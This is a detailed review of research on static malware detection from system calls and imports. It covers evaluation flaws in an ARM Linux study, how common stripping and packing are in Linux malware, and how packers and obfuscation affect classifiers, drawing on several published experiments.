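A user needs to know how often the detector is wrong about a file, but the matrix counts calls, so a file with many calls counts for more than a file with few. Ramamoorthy and colleagues state that the model gives all the calls in a file the same label, but this doesn't show that its real performance is better than the matrix indicates, as they infer. If the misjudged benign files were of average length for benign files, the 8,820 wrong entries would come from about 236 files, or 19% of the benign collection. If they were as long as the average malicious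 file, the entries would come from only about 60 files, or 5%. Likewise, the 5,065 entries for missed malware could come from about 35 malicious files of average length (3%) or from about 136 files as short as the average benign one (12%).

Even a 5% false-positive rate would be high for a scanner that checks every program on a device, because 200 benign programs would produce about ten false alarms.

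It is also unclear which files the matrix covers. Ramamoorthy and colleagues used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. A fifth of the data would be about 41,700 entries, but the matrix contains all 208,572. Either it includes the files used for training, which would make the classifier look more accurate than it is, or it combines several rounds in which different files served as the test set. The published description doesn't specify which. If a file had entries in both the training and test data, the classifier could also recognise it by its scores and counts, which are the same for all its entries. The data was shuffled in batches grouped by file, which suggests that each file's entries were kept together, but Ramamoorthy and colleagues don't say outright that no file was in both parts.

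Keeping each file's entries together would not fully separate the training and test data if the collection contained nearly identical files. Such files are common in Linux malware because the source code of some botnets is public and many people have made their own versions. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe no step for removing near-duplicates. For *EMBER2024*, a benchmark of 3.2 million files, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) compared similarity hashes, short codes that are alike for files with similar contents. They discarded any file too close to one they had already chosen from the same week.

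Ramamoorthy and colleagues also list six earlier detectors that used system calls recorded while programs ran, with reported accuracies of about 93% to 99%. They put their own F1 of 96.86% in the same column as those accuracies. The accuracy calculated from their matrix is 93.3%, at the lower end of that range, but it counts entries, and the earlier studies used other collections of malware. The comparison therefore does not show whether static or dynamic extraction works better.

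### Telling files apart without looking at behaviour

Public collections of ARM malware seem unusually easy to separate from benign software. For *Exposing the Cracks*, a 2025 study of data quality, Sanna, Canavese and colleagues collected 30,304 malicious ARM files from the public archives MalwareBazaar and VirusShare, and 65,112 benign ones from the Debian Linux distribution. They disassembled each file and counted how often each type of processor instruction occurred. Their classifiers received only these counts, not the order of the instructions or which system calls the program made.

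The researchers trained on the oldest 75% of the files and tested on the newest 25%, so that no training file was newer than the test files. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of malicious files labeled correctly and the percentage of benign files labeled correctly. The count of one instruction, a conditional multiply-and-add, gave about 78%. Counts of three instructions gave about 98%. The 20 instructions that were individually worst at separating malicious from benign files still gave between 90% and 97% together, depending on the classifier.

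A multiply-and-add instruction seems unlikely to indicate malicious intent. The classifiers were more likely detecting differences in how the files were built, such as which compiler and processor settings the programmers used. Age may also play a part, since 77% of the benign files dated from 2022, compared with 26% of the malicious ones.

One of the three instructions is `swi`, an older name for the ARM instruction that makes a system call. It appeared 34.54 times in the average malicious file and 0.04 times in the average benign one. This gap is weaker support for system-call features than its size suggests, because it probably reflects how the programs were linked more than what they do. Most Linux malware is statically linked, while benign Debian programs usually leave system calls to shared libraries.

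The same difference could explain much of the gap between 146 and 37 calls per file in the experiment by Ramamoorthy and colleagues. A statically linked file that still has its symbols can contain the names of many library functions, including some that the program never calls, whereas a dynamically linked file contains only the names of the functions it imports. They do not report how many of their files were statically linked, so this explanation is untested. One test would be to compile benign programs the same way as the malware and check whether the classifier still labels them benign.

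Sanna and colleagues suggest that the lack of variety may arise because public archives contain too much of certain kinds of malware, or because Linux malware really is this uniform. Nearly half of their malicious files belonged to one family, the botnet Mirai, and another 15% to the related botnet Gafgyt. If Linux malware really is this uniform, a simple detector could work well in practice for some time, even if it recognises how the malware was built rather than what it does, but its accuracy would depend on malware authors continuing to build their programs the same way.

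### The missing test on packed files

Ramamoorthy and colleagues do not report results separately for packed or obfuscated files. They also do not say how many of the 1,117 malicious files were packed or stripped, so the overall score cannot be divided into easier and harder cases. The collection may have included some packed files, since the 2,000-function limit would not have excluded them.

In the published peer reviews of Ramamoorthy and colleagues' paper, one reviewer wrote that static methods tend to do worse when malware authors use encryption or techniques for evading antivirus software, and asked the researchers to comment on this. The introduction to the preprint, posted on July 3, 2024, mentioned only that static analysis misses indirect system calls. The introduction to the version published on July 23 adds that it is not effective against extensive obfuscation or encryption,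 but the researchers did not add an experiment to measure the effect. Another reviewer noted that all the files were for ARM and wrote that, without a detailed error analysis, there was room for scepticism about how robust the results were under different conditions.

Several years earlier, in the survey *Understanding Linux Malware*, Cozzi, Graziano and colleagues had already criticised previous classifiers based on static features of Linux files, partly because stripping or packing could easily defeat them. How much this matters for the 96.86% score depends on how common stripping and packing are.

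### How often Linux malware is packed, stripped or statically linked

Cozzi and colleagues examined 10,548 malicious Linux files submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal between November 2016 and November 2017. They tried to include at least one file from each family seen on each day, so that the most common botnets would not dominate the sample. To find packed files, they looked for signs such as highly random bytes, few imported symbols and little code that a disassembler could read.

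The researchers identified 380 packed files, or 3.6% of the collection. All but three used UPX or a modified version of it. The modifications stopped the standard UPX tool from unpacking the files, but the underlying compression was the same, and the researchers' own tool recovered all but three of the packed programs. They contrast this with Windows, where malware authors can choose among hundreds of packers.

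Stripping was much more common. More than 80% of the malicious files were statically linked, and 24% of these were stripped, as were 33% of the dynamically linked files. The table below gives these figures as approximate shares of the whole collection, assuming exactly 80% were statically linked, and shows the consequences for an extractor that relies on names.

| How the file was built | Approximate share | What an extractor can learn from names |
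|---|---|---|
| Statically linked, with symbols | 61% | Wrappers in the file, including some the program never uses |
| Statically linked and stripped | 19% | Little or nothing |
| Dynamically linked, with symbols | 13% | Imported wrappers, and the names of the program's own functions |
| Dynamically linked and stripped | 7% | Imported wrappers |

An extractor of this kind could therefore have read names in about four out of five files. The main obstacle was static linking combined with stripping, which affected about five times as many files as packing did. (The groups overlap because packing usually removes the original names too.) For these files, a tool needs the more demanding methods from the previous section.

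Damaged file headers caused trouble less often. Cozzi and colleagues found 211 files, or 2%, that had invalid values in their headers but could still run on Linux. The inspection program readelf reported errors on 166 of these and the Python library pyelftools on 107, while the commercial disassembler IDA handled them all. Two extractors that use the same kind of feature could therefore give different results on such files because they open them with different software.

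A larger and more recent collection has more stripped files. Carrillo-Mondéjar and Rodríguez (2025), in *Identifying runtime libraries in statically linked linux binaries*, gathered 56,502 malicious Linux files from VirusShare. Of these, 50,286 (89%) were statically linked, and about 54% of the whole collection was stripped. They do not give the share that was both, but it must lie between about 43%, if every dynamically linked file was stripped, and about 54%, if none was. An extractor that relied on names would thus have found little in about half of these files, compared with about a fifth of the earlier collection.

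This shows that results on one collection may not carry over to another. A detector could score well on files with symbols and fail on half of the malware in a different archive. Stripping did not necessarily become more common, though. Cozzi and colleagues selected files across many families, while the VirusShare files came from an archive without that kind of sampling, and the mix of processors may also differ.

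Ramamoorthy and colleagues rely on symbols more than these figures justify. They argue that Linux programs, unlike Windows ones, have built-in debugging information that gives their analysis rich context. However, this information is optional in Linux files, and stripping removes it.

### Whether packing is still rare

The evidence that packing is rare in Linux malware comes largely from one period. Carrillo-Mondéjar and colleagues used the collection of Cozzi and colleagues and report that about 3% of the malware was packed. They suggest that small devices have too little memory and power to run much antivirus software, so malware authors have little reason to hide their code. They discarded the packed files before testing classifiers that sorted malware into families. Static features worked well on the remaining files, which they attribute mainly to the lack of obfuscation. Their result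 therefore shows how such features perform once packed files have been removed.

Carrillo-Mondéjar and Rodríguez also describe packing as uncommon in malware for internet-connected devices, and say that malware authors who do pack their files mostly use UPX, which is trivial to undo. They cite earlier studies for this and did not measure packing in their own 56,502 files.

Newer figures show that packing continues, but none gives a current rate for Linux. MalwareBazaar's *SUSP_ELF_LNX_UPX_Compressed_File* page lists 20,101 matches between July 2021 and October 2025 for a rule that detects UPX-compressed Linux files. The page does not include the number of Linux files checked in that period, so the matches cannot be converted to a percentage. The rule also detects only files packed with UPX.

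Joyce and colleagues collected files between September 2023 and December 2024 and labelled 99,235 of them with the name of a packer. This is about 6% of the 1.6 million malicious files in their training and test sets. But the labels come from the names that antivirus products give to malware, which often don't mention a packer, so the true share of packed files is probably higher. The figure also combines Linux files with Windows, Android and PDF files.

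*Binary-30K* (2025), a collection of about 30,000 files, suggests a much higher rate of packing across platforms. It reports entropy, the randomness of a file's bytes, on a scale from 0 to 8, where compressed or encrypted data is usually close to 8. Among the malicious files, 36.9% scored above 7, compared with 1.4% of the benign ones. High entropy is a sign of packing but not proof, since an ordinary program may contain compressed images. More than half of the files are for Windows, so the figure does not contradict the low rates for Linux. It does suggest that a detector designed for Linux would have to handle far more packed files if adapted to Windows.

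If about 4% of malicious files were packed, a detector could miss all of them and still have recall as high as 96%. A high overall score on Linux malware therefore doesn't rule out complete failure on packed files. Researchers can rule it out only by reporting results for packed files separately.

### Newer data sets

No other team appears to have repeated Ramamoorthy and colleagues' experiment by the end of 2026, either on the same files or on packed ones. Repeating it would be feasible, since radare2 is free and one of the reviewers notes that the original team published the essential data. Ramamoorthy and colleagues proposed extending the method to other processors and adding features such as text strings and file headers.

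EMBER2024 would suit a larger test. Its Linux files comprise 16,000 benign files, 16,000 malicious files, and another 386 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. But the features supplied for these files cover only general properties, text strings and the distribution of bytes, not system calls or imported functions. Joyce and colleagues report that this limited set still works for classifying Linux malware.

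To test system-call features on the benchmark, researchers would have to download the original files through VirusTotal and extract the calls themselves. They could then check whether the calls add anything to the byte and string features, which are much easier to obtain. The 386 files that initially escaped detection would be a useful, harder test, although Joyce and colleagues did not choose them for being packed or obfuscated.

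### Call sequences on Windows

An older experiment on Windows used the order of calls, which the ARM experiment did not. *A Comparison of Static, Dynamic, and Hybrid Analysis for Malware Detection* (Damodaran, Di Troia and colleagues, 2022) compared sequences of API calls taken from the code with sequences recorded as the programs ran. The work builds on Damodaran's 2015 master's report, so the malware is more than a decade old. The features are names of Windows functions such as CreateFile, so the results are indirect evidence about system calls.

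The researchers used 745 malicious files from six families and 40 benign programs that come with Windows, such as Notepad and the calculator. They obtained the static sequences by disassembling the files with IDA, and the dynamic ones by running the programs in a sandbox for a fixed time. For both, they kept the function names and discarded the arguments.

They trained a hidden Markov model for each family. This is a statistical model of sequences that moves between a small number of hidden states, each of which produces some calls more often than others. One state might mostly produce calls that handle files, for instance, and another calls that use the network. Three sets of probabilities define the model: π for the state it starts in, A for moving from one state to another, and B for producing each call in each state. The probability that the model λ = (A, B, π) produces the calls o₁,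 o₂, …, o_T is

P(O | λ) = Σ π(x₁) B(x₁, o₁) A(x₁, x₂) B(x₂, o₂) … A(x_{T−1}, x_T) B(x_T, o_T),

where the sum covers every possible sequence of hidden states x₁, …, x_T. Training adjusts the three sets of probabilities to make the family's own sequences as likely as possible. The model can then score a new file by how well its calls fit the family.

For each family, the researchers trained the model on four-fifths of the malicious files and scored the remaining fifth along with the benign programs. They repeated this five times so that each malicious file was tested once. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

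| Family | Files | Static training and scoring | Dynamic training and scoring | Dynamic training, static scoring | Static training, dynamic scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harebot | 45 | 0.783 | 0.987 | 0.578 | 0.567 |
| Security Shield | 50 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.956 | 0.873 |
| Smart HDD | 50 | 0.790 | 0.981 | 0.776 | 0.733 |
| Winwebsec | 200 | 0.997 | 0.976 | 0.730 | 0.643 |
| Zbot | 200 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.936 | 0.888 |
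| ZeroAccess | 200 | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.701 | 0.911 |

Static sequences did about as well as dynamic ones for four of the six families, and slightly better for three of those, but much worse for Harebot and Smart HDD. The dynamic results were more consistent, with every family scoring above 0.97. Damodaran and colleagues do not explain why the two families were harder to recognise from their code, and they do not report which files were packed.

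For all six families, training on traces and then scoring static sequences gave worse results than using static sequences for both. The combination had seemed promising because training happens only once, so it can use a slow but accurate method, while scoring has to be fast. One likely reason for the worse results is that the order of calls in the code can differ from the order in which they run, as the backup program in the first section illustrated. A detector that scores static sequences should therefore be trained on them too.

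The AUC does not depend on the ratio of benign to malicious files. To test whether the ranking holds when benign files are far more common, the researchers copied each benign score up to 1,000 times and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve instead. The copies lower precision but leave recall unchanged. The fully dynamic method's lead grew with the number of copies, so the small differences between static and dynamic sequences in the table could matter more on an ordinary computer.

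Dambra and colleagues found the opposite ranking, but their static features included much more than calls, whereas Damodaran and colleagues compared statically extracted calls with calls recorded at run time. A file whose calls are hard to read can still contain plenty of other static evidence.

All 40 benign files in the Windows experiment are small utilities from the same company, so a model might separate them from malware by programming style. Because each model learned one family and was tested on other members of that family, the scores do not measure how well the method would detect a new kind of malware.

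Damodaran and colleagues repeated the experiment with sequences of opcodes, the names of processor instructions. Static opcode sequences generally did worse than static API calls. For Security Shield, the AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.503, and for Winwebsec from 0.997 to 0.661. Smart HDD was the exception, with an AUC that rose from 0.790 to 0.995. The researchers think the obfuscation in use at the time changed the instructions a great deal but the API calls only a little. They did not test this explanation. They warn that malware authors could probably obfuscate the calls too with some more effort, which might greatly reduce the advantage of using them.

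## What packing does to call features

Damodaran and colleagues thought that the obfuscation of their day changed a program's instructions greatly but its API calls only slightly. Packing hides both, so a static extractor instead finds the unpacking routine's calls and perhaps some remnants of the original import table. Classifiers have still labelled many packed files correctly, often using information largely unrelated to calls. The largest experiments used Windows programs and their imports rather than Linux system calls.

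### What an extractor finds in a packed file

Roundy and Miller (2012), in *Binary-Code Obfuscations in Prevalent Packer Tools*, describe how UPX packs a Windows program and treat most other packers as more elaborate versions of the same scheme. UPX compresses the code and data and changes the file's entry point, the address where execution begins, so that the unpacking routine runs first. The routine restores the code and data to their original memory addresses and then jumps to the original entry point.

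UPX also compresses the import table, because the table shrinks well and would otherwise reveal a lot about the program. According to Roundy and Miller, UPX replaces it with a much smaller table that lists only two functions, LoadLibrary and GetProcAddress. LoadLibrary loads a library into memory, and GetProcAddress finds the address of a function in it. The unpacking routine can use them to rebuild the original table when the program starts.

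Packing the backup program from the first section would put all five of its system calls inside the compressed data. An extractor that looks for system-call instructions would find only those in the unpacking routine, such as requests for memory. Its control-flow graph would stop at the jump to the original program, because the file has no readable code for that address. An extractor that relies on imported names would find only the names in the replacement table. Either tool could finish without an error and produce a short, plausible list of calls that describes the packer.

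Static extraction may miss even the packer's own calls. Most packers use a small loop to unpack a larger unpacking routine, which then restores the program. In files packed with ASProtect, 99.1% of the packer's code appears only at run time.

The replacement import table can also be misleading. Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues (2015) note in *SoK: Deep Packer Inspection* that packers commonly erase the original table and rebuild it just before the original program starts. The packed file may then declare different functions or none, so an imported name does not prove that the original program used that function.

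### Six levels of packer complexity

Packers differ in how they restore the program. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues sorted them into six types by how hard it is to recover the original code at run time. They applied the scheme to 685 files made with 389 off-the-shelf packers, and to 6,088 malicious files that appeared to use custom packers and were submitted to a public sandbox between 2007 and 2014.

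| Type | How the packer restores the program | Off-the-shelf packers | Custom packers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One routine unpacks the whole program and then starts it | 25.3% | 7.3% |
| II | Several routines run in sequence, each unpacking the next | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| III | Several routines run, with jumps back to earlier ones | 51.4% | 65.6% |
| IV | Some packer code keeps running alongside the program, but the whole program is in memory at some point | 12.6% | 13.8% |
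| V | The packer restores the program piece by piece, as each piece is needed | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| VI | The packer restores one piece at a time and hides it again after use | 1.8% | 0.2% |

UPX belongs to Type I. The researchers found no clear trend towards more complex custom packers over the period, and suggest that a typical Type III packer may already have been enough to defeat automated scanners. Their scheme excludes protectors that translate a program into a private instruction language, because these never restore the original code.

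The types matter less to a static extractor than to an analyst who wants to run the program and copy its code from memory, because even a Type I packer can compress all the original code. How much of the import table a packer keeps seems to be a separate design choice. UPX is Type I, PECompact is Type III, and the version of Obsidium that Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues examined is Type IV. All three packers left some useful imports in later tests by Aghakhani and colleagues.

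Packer complexity is also a poor sign of malice. Aghakhani and colleagues used the same analysis framework and detected unpacking behaviour in 34,044 programs. Among these, 88% of the benign programs and 90% of the malicious ones used Type III packers.

### Imports that survive packing

In the test from the first section, API imports alone were enough for 89.11% accuracy on UPX-packed programs. When Aghakhani and colleagues packed the programs with tElock, Themida or kkrunchy instead, imports were no longer useful for detecting malware.

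These tests used two large collections of Windows programs. The "wild" dataset contained 50,724 programs observed in 2017: 4,396 unpacked benign ones, 12,647 packed benign ones and 33,681 packed malicious ones. The researchers identified packing partly by running each program and watching for code it wrote to memory and then executed. They discarded malware in which they had detected no packing. This was sensible, because a manual check of 20 such files found unpacking routines in 18.

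They then packed the same programs with nine commercial or free packers and a tenth they wrote themselves. None of the nine could process every program. The resulting "lab" dataset had 341,444 files, and about 95% of them behaved like the originals when run in a sandbox.

From each file, the researchers extracted about 56,500 features in nine families:

- API imports
- imported libraries
- file headers
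- sections, the parts into which a Windows file divides its code and data
- the Rich header, a record of the tools used to build the program
- sequences of bytes
- sequences of processor instructions
- text strings
- the file's size and entropy

The main classifier was a random forest. Unless an experiment required something else, training and test sets had equal numbers of benign and malicious files, and the results are averages over five random splits.

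In one experiment, the researchers trained and tested a separate classifier for each packer. The last column below shows error rates for classifiers that received only instruction sequences, and the other error rates are for classifiers that received all nine feature families.

| Packer | Import features used | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy with instruction sequences alone |
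|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petite | 769 | 3.54% | 3.17% | 89.01% |
| PELock | 752 | 7.21% | 2.70% | 88.72% |
| UPX | 750 | 3.95% | 4.98% | 77.04% |
| MPRESS | 633 | 8.10% | 4.18% | 88.27% |
| PECompact | 565 | 9.93% | 6.02% | 65.75% |
| Obsidium | 507 | 5.53% | 4.39% | about 50% |
| tElock | 4 | 6.06% | 8.85% | about 50% |
| Themida | 2 | 6.45% | 3.23% | about 50% |
| kkrunchy | 0 | 9.38% | 6.93% | 77.25% |

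The classifier for Themida used only two import features and still made few errors. Across the classifiers for all nine packers, only one import feature ranked among the 50 most important, in the classifier for UPX. Header features alone gave more than 90% accuracy for every packer, and section features alone gave between 91% and 97%. Imports could therefore help with some packers, but the classifiers were accurate without them.

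### Why UPX leaves a trace

Roundy and Miller describe a replacement table with only two functions, but Aghakhani and colleagues report that UPX keeps one function from each library. Windows then loads those libraries when the program starts, so the unpacking routine does not have to.

Their data supports this description. The graphics function GetDC was in the import tables of 34% of the benign programs packed with UPX and 15% of the malicious ones. It would have been in none of them if UPX left only LoadLibrary and GetProcAddress. Roundy and Miller present their account as an abstract view, so it may omit this detail.

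For the packers that preserve some imports, Aghakhani and colleagues found that the number of imports left was one of the most important features. They also name ShellExecuteA, which opens or runs a file, as a particularly distinctive import. It can't have helped much by itself with UPX, where it appeared in 11.8% of the benign files and 11.7% of the malicious ones, but it may have been useful in combination with other features.

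The same import can suggest opposite verdicts after different packers. RegCloseKey, which closes an entry in the Windows settings database, survived as follows:

| Packer | Benign files with RegCloseKey | Malicious files with RegCloseKey |
|---|---|---|
| UPX | 29.5% | 15.9% |
| Obsidium | 16.1% | 53.0% |

Files packed with Obsidium would mislead a classifier that had learned from UPX-packed files to treat RegCloseKey as a sign that a file is benign. Some imports probably come from the packer. MessageBoxA was in about 99% of the files packed with Petite, whether benign or malicious, but in fewer than 2% of those packed with UPX.

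The accuracy of 89.11% may also partly reflect earlier packing. About 91% of the programs in the wild dataset, including all the malware, were already packed when the researchers packed them again, so UPX was often reducing import tables that another packer had already altered. If malware authors and legitimate companies had favoured different packers, the imports could have distinguished the two groups by packer rather than by the programs inside. The published results combine programs that were previously packed with those that were not, so they cannot show how much this mattered.

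### Learning to recognise the packer

If the malware in a training set is usually packed and the benign software is not, a classifier may learn to treat packing as a sign of malice. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this by training on unpacked benign programs and packed malicious ones from the wild dataset. The classifier wrongly flagged 2.64% of new unpacked benign programs but 23.40% of packed benign ones.

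Including packed benign programs does not remove the bias if they use different packers from the malware. In the wild dataset, the researchers' signature tools identified one packer, dxpack, in 2,293 malicious files and no benign ones. A classifier could label these files malicious from signs of dxpack alone. Packers are also easy to tell apart. A classifier trained to identify the packer of each file in the lab dataset had precision and recall of about 99.99% for all nine packers.

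To measure the largest effect this could have, the researchers trained a classifier on benign programs packed with four of the packers and malicious programs packed with the other five. They then swapped the two groups of packers in the test set. Depending on how they divided the packers, accuracy ranged from 0.01% to 12.57%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The classifier had learned to identify the packer and assign the label that went with it in training.

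In an experiment that used the lab packers equally for benign and malicious files, gradually replacing the unpacked benign programs in the training set with packed ones reduced the false positive rate on packed programs from 99.76% to 16.03%. But a training set can also have too few unpacked programs. The same change with files from the wild dataset raised the false positive rate on unpacked programs from 3.18% to 16.24%.

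Commercial detectors showed a similar bias. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious files for each packer to VirusTotal. They examined the verdicts of six products that their makers or VirusTotal described as using machine learning on static features. Each product flagged more than two-thirds of the benign files for every packer, and some flagged about 90%. The products may have changed since, but researchers often use VirusTotal verdicts to label training data, so a benign program once flagged because of its packer may enter a new training set as malware.

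The same could happen with system-call features. All files packed by the same version of a simple packer might yield nearly the same short list of calls, because each would contain nearly the same unpacking routine. If most of the packed files in the training data were malicious, a classifier could learn that list as a sign of malware and then flag every benign program packed by that packer.

### Packers missing from the training data

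A detector will eventually have to classify files from a packer that was not in its training data. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues cite earlier reports that 35% of packed malware used packing routines written by the malware's developers. To test this situation, Aghakhani and colleagues trained classifiers on files from eight of their nine packers and tested them on files from the ninth.

The false positive rate was between 5% and 17% for six packers, but 43.65% for tElock, 47.49% for PECompact and 83.06% for kkrunchy. The false negative rate stayed below 5% for all nine, so an unfamiliar packer mainly caused the classifier to flag benign programs as malware.

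The classifier did not need to recover what the programs did to get good results on the six packers. Its most important features were byte sequences from the headers of CAB files, a compressed archive format, stored among the programs' resources (icons, text and other embedded data). Most packers left these headers readable. They occurred in about 39% of the benign programs in the wild dataset but only 4% of the malicious ones, although a CAB file is not itself evidence that a program is harmless. Kkrunchy caused so many errors because the classifier had also learned to use version information in the resources, which kkrunchy removes.

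Classifiers did worse when they were trained on one dataset and tested on the other. A classifier trained on the wild dataset reached at most 78.19% accuracy on files from any of the nine packers, and its false positive rates ranged from 43% for Themida to 100% for kkrunchy. A classifier trained on the lab dataset missed 41.84% of the packed malware in the wild dataset and flagged 7.27% of the packed benign programs as malware.

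The 41.84% figure is probably the best guide to how such a detector would perform in practice, because the malware carried whatever packing its authors had chosen. But the researchers did not separate older files from newer ones, so the figure does not measure how a detector trained on past malware would handle packers that appear later.

### Full encryption

A packer can leave little information about the original program behind. The tenth packer, which Aghakhani and colleagues wrote themselves, encrypts the entire original program with the standard cipher AES and attaches the result to a small program that decrypts and starts it. Every packed file then has the same headers, import table and readable code, and only the encrypted data differs.

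A classifier trained and tested on these files still reached 72.67% accuracy, partly because benign programs in the collection tended to be larger. The classifier could use file size directly, and a larger block of encrypted data also raised the entropy of the whole file. Without these two features, accuracy fell to 56.85%. The remaining advantage came from how the researchers had chosen byte sequences and text strings as features. They had selected these from a collection with more malicious files than benign ones, which favoured sequences that happened to occur in the encrypted malware. When they repeated the selection with equal numbers of both, accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

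In this situation, call features cannot distinguish malware from legitimate software. Whether the classifier represents them as a set, a list of counts or a graph, they would be the same for every file, so it would have to give every file the same verdict. It would either raise false alarms on legitimate software or miss the malware.

### Tables and graphs after UPX

The effect of packing also depends on how a detector represents the file. In *A Unified Comparison of Tabular and Graph-Based Feature Representations*, Bettaieb, Lucca and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of detector on the same Windows programs. They collected 6,792 benign files from a clean Windows installation and a public software repository, and an equal number of malicious files from 18 common families. They trained the detectors on 70% of the files and tested them on the rest, reserving the newer malware for testing.

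Two of the detectors used static features. The first received a table of 2,381 numbers for each file, covering properties such as headers, sections, strings, byte frequencies and imports. The second, a neural network, received a graph of which functions call one another, plus a control-flow graph of each function. The other two used tables and graphs built from two-minute sandbox runs.

All four detectors were about 99% accurate or better on the unpacked test files. Bettaieb and colleagues then packed the test files with UPX, without retraining the detectors. The false positive rates in the table below are calculated from the published balanced accuracy and recall.

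| Features | Balanced accuracy | Malicious files detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static table | 0.947 | 96.3% | about 7% |
| Static graphs | 0.528 | 100% | about 94% |
| Dynamic table | 0.927 | 86.1% | about 1% |
| Dynamic graphs | 0.732 | 86.6% | about 40% |

The detector with static graphs caught every malicious file because it flagged nearly every file as malicious. When a program is packed with UPX, a disassembler recovers mainly the unpacking routine, so the graphs of very different programs probably looked similar. Other detectors that use call graphs may have the same problem, although the graphs here showed calls between functions rather than system calls.

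The static table still worked surprisingly well after packing, with a score of 0.947. Packing changed most of its features, and the detector used only three of the unchanged ones. The changed values must still have differed enough between benign and malicious files for the detector to separate them. The score does not show that the imports remained useful, because they were only one part of the table and were not tested separately.

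The packed test set was also much smaller than the original. UPX could pack only 32% of the malicious test files and 22% of the benign ones, or roughly 650 and 450 files. These files may have been easier or harder to classify than the rest, and Bettaieb and colleagues do not report how the detectors scored on them before packing. Some of the change in accuracy could therefore come from the difference in files rather than from packing.

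In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) proposed a procedure that avoids this problem. They score a detector on a set of files, then alter the files and score it again, and the difference measures the alteration's effect. Their packing test applied UPX to both benign and malicious files, but the machine-learning detectors they examined used raw bytes rather than calls.

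The results for dynamic features are harder to explain. UPX restores the original program when the file runs, so a sandbox should record much the same behaviour as before packing. Bettaieb and colleagues suggest that unpacking used up some of the two minutes allowed for each run. But UPX usually unpacks a program very quickly, so the smaller selection of files may be at least as good an explanation.

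### What the classifiers rely on

*Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026) supports the view that static classifiers can do well on packed files without information about what the programs do. Mohammed and Zhang reanalysed the wild dataset of Aghakhani and colleagues. They trained neural networks on 4,396 packed malicious programs and 4,396 benign ones, and raised the share of packed benign programs from zero to 100% in six steps. To see which features mattered most, they used TRUSTEE, which builds a small decision tree that imitates a classifier.

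When all the benign programs were unpacked, the most important feature was usually the text string "QQSV". Microsoft's compiler often produces a sequence of four common processor instructions whose bytes spell "QQSV" when read as text. The string was in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign programs but fewer than 400 of the malicious ones, because packing had compressed or encrypted the code that contained it. The classifier was therefore partly detecting whether a program's code was readable.

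Once the training data included packed benign programs, the classifiers relied mostly on byte sequences from digital certificates, which software companies use to sign their products. In one run, such a sequence occurred in 67% of the packed benign programs and 4% of the packed malicious ones. Certificates remained the main signal even when every program was packed. Imports and instruction sequences were secondary.

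Mohammed and Zhang judged that at least 85% of the important features were unrelated to malicious behaviour. The true share of unrelated features could be higher, because they counted instruction sequences as behavioural, and many of these in a packed file may belong to the unpacking routine. However, TRUSTEE ranks features by their importance in a small tree that imitates the classifier. The tree may use one feature and ignore others that carry nearly the same information, which makes the classifier look more dependent on that feature than it is.

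The researchers also analysed EMBER, a separate collection of Windows programs. In one run, all the feature importance went to the GetDC import, and in another it went to a measure of byte randomness. Ordinary programs use GetDC to draw on the screen, so an import can be a strong statistical signal without revealing anything malicious.

This helps explain why Dambra and colleagues found almost no correlation between the use of off-the-shelf packers and the accuracy of their static models. The correlation was 0.015 for separating malicious from benign files and 0.0001 for identifying malware families. Their models used many features besides imports, some of which packing leaves intact or changes in recognisable ways. Dambra and colleagues warn that newer protectors could be designed to defeat static models.

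A detector can therefore classify a packed file correctly without relying on the program's own calls. A detector that uses only call features has fewer alternatives, so it is a better test of whether those features survive packing. *Delphi Scanner* (Brahimi, Cohadon and colleagues, 2026) describes such a detector for Windows. It passes up to 512 imported names to a neural network in the order the file lists them, library by library, which is not the order in which the program calls the functions. The detector reached 95.35% accuracy in an evaluation on more than 190,000 files.

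Brahimi and colleagues also tested paired packed and unpacked programs and concluded that the detector generalises beyond its training data. For packed files, this conclusion depends on the false positive rate as well as the detection rate, because a classifier that flagged every packed file would detect all packed malware.

Because packing can make an import list incomplete, the detector shows the user the file's entropy and warns of functions that load others at run time. The neural network receives neither the entropy nor the warning, so if UPX has cut a long import list down to a few names, the network classifies the program from those names alone.

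### Packed Linux files

No published experiment appears to have measured how well statically extracted system calls or imports work on packed Linux files. The Windows results may overstate how well they would work, because the 89.11% accuracy after UPX depended on imports that the packer had preserved, and packed Linux files may leave no similar trace for a detector to use. Cozzi and colleagues used a lack of imported symbols as one of their signs that a Linux file was packed.

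Linux detectors also risk learning that packing means malware. Past collections of Linux malware contained few packed files, but researchers often take their benign files from distributions such as Debian, whose programs are rarely packed. Nearly every packed file in the training data could then be malicious. The detector would score well on packed malware in a test set drawn from the same sources, but that set would contain too few packed benign programs to reveal the false alarms.

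A useful experiment would pack both benign and malicious Linux programs and extract their system calls before and after packing. It would report false positives and false negatives for the packed files separately, and test the detector on at least one packer missing from its training data. Almost all the packed Linux malware that Cozzi and colleagues collected used UPX or one of its variants, so even an experiment with a few packers could cover much of it.

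## Obfuscation that hides calls in unpacked code

Packing makes nearly all of a program's code unreadable until it runs. Other kinds of obfuscation leave the code in the file but disrupt one of the steps in turning its bytes into a list of calls. The damage depends on which step fails and whether the detector's features need it. For Linux and Windows programs, most published evidence comes from small demonstrations. The large experiments used Android apps, and their features are calls to platform functions rather than to the kernel.

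### Disguised calls and missing names

An extractor that follows the control-flow graph uses call and jump instructions to determine where execution can go next. Obfuscation can replace these with other instructions that have the same effect. The graph then lacks some of the program's real connections, and a disassembler that follows those connections to find more code may miss some of it or decode it wrongly. *Static Disassembly of Obfuscated Binaries* (Kruegel, Robertson and colleagues, 2004) reported that techniques for foiling disassembly kept the best tools of the time from correctly decoding a substantial fraction of a program. The paper also presented methods that did substantially better, so part of the loss came from how those tools worked.

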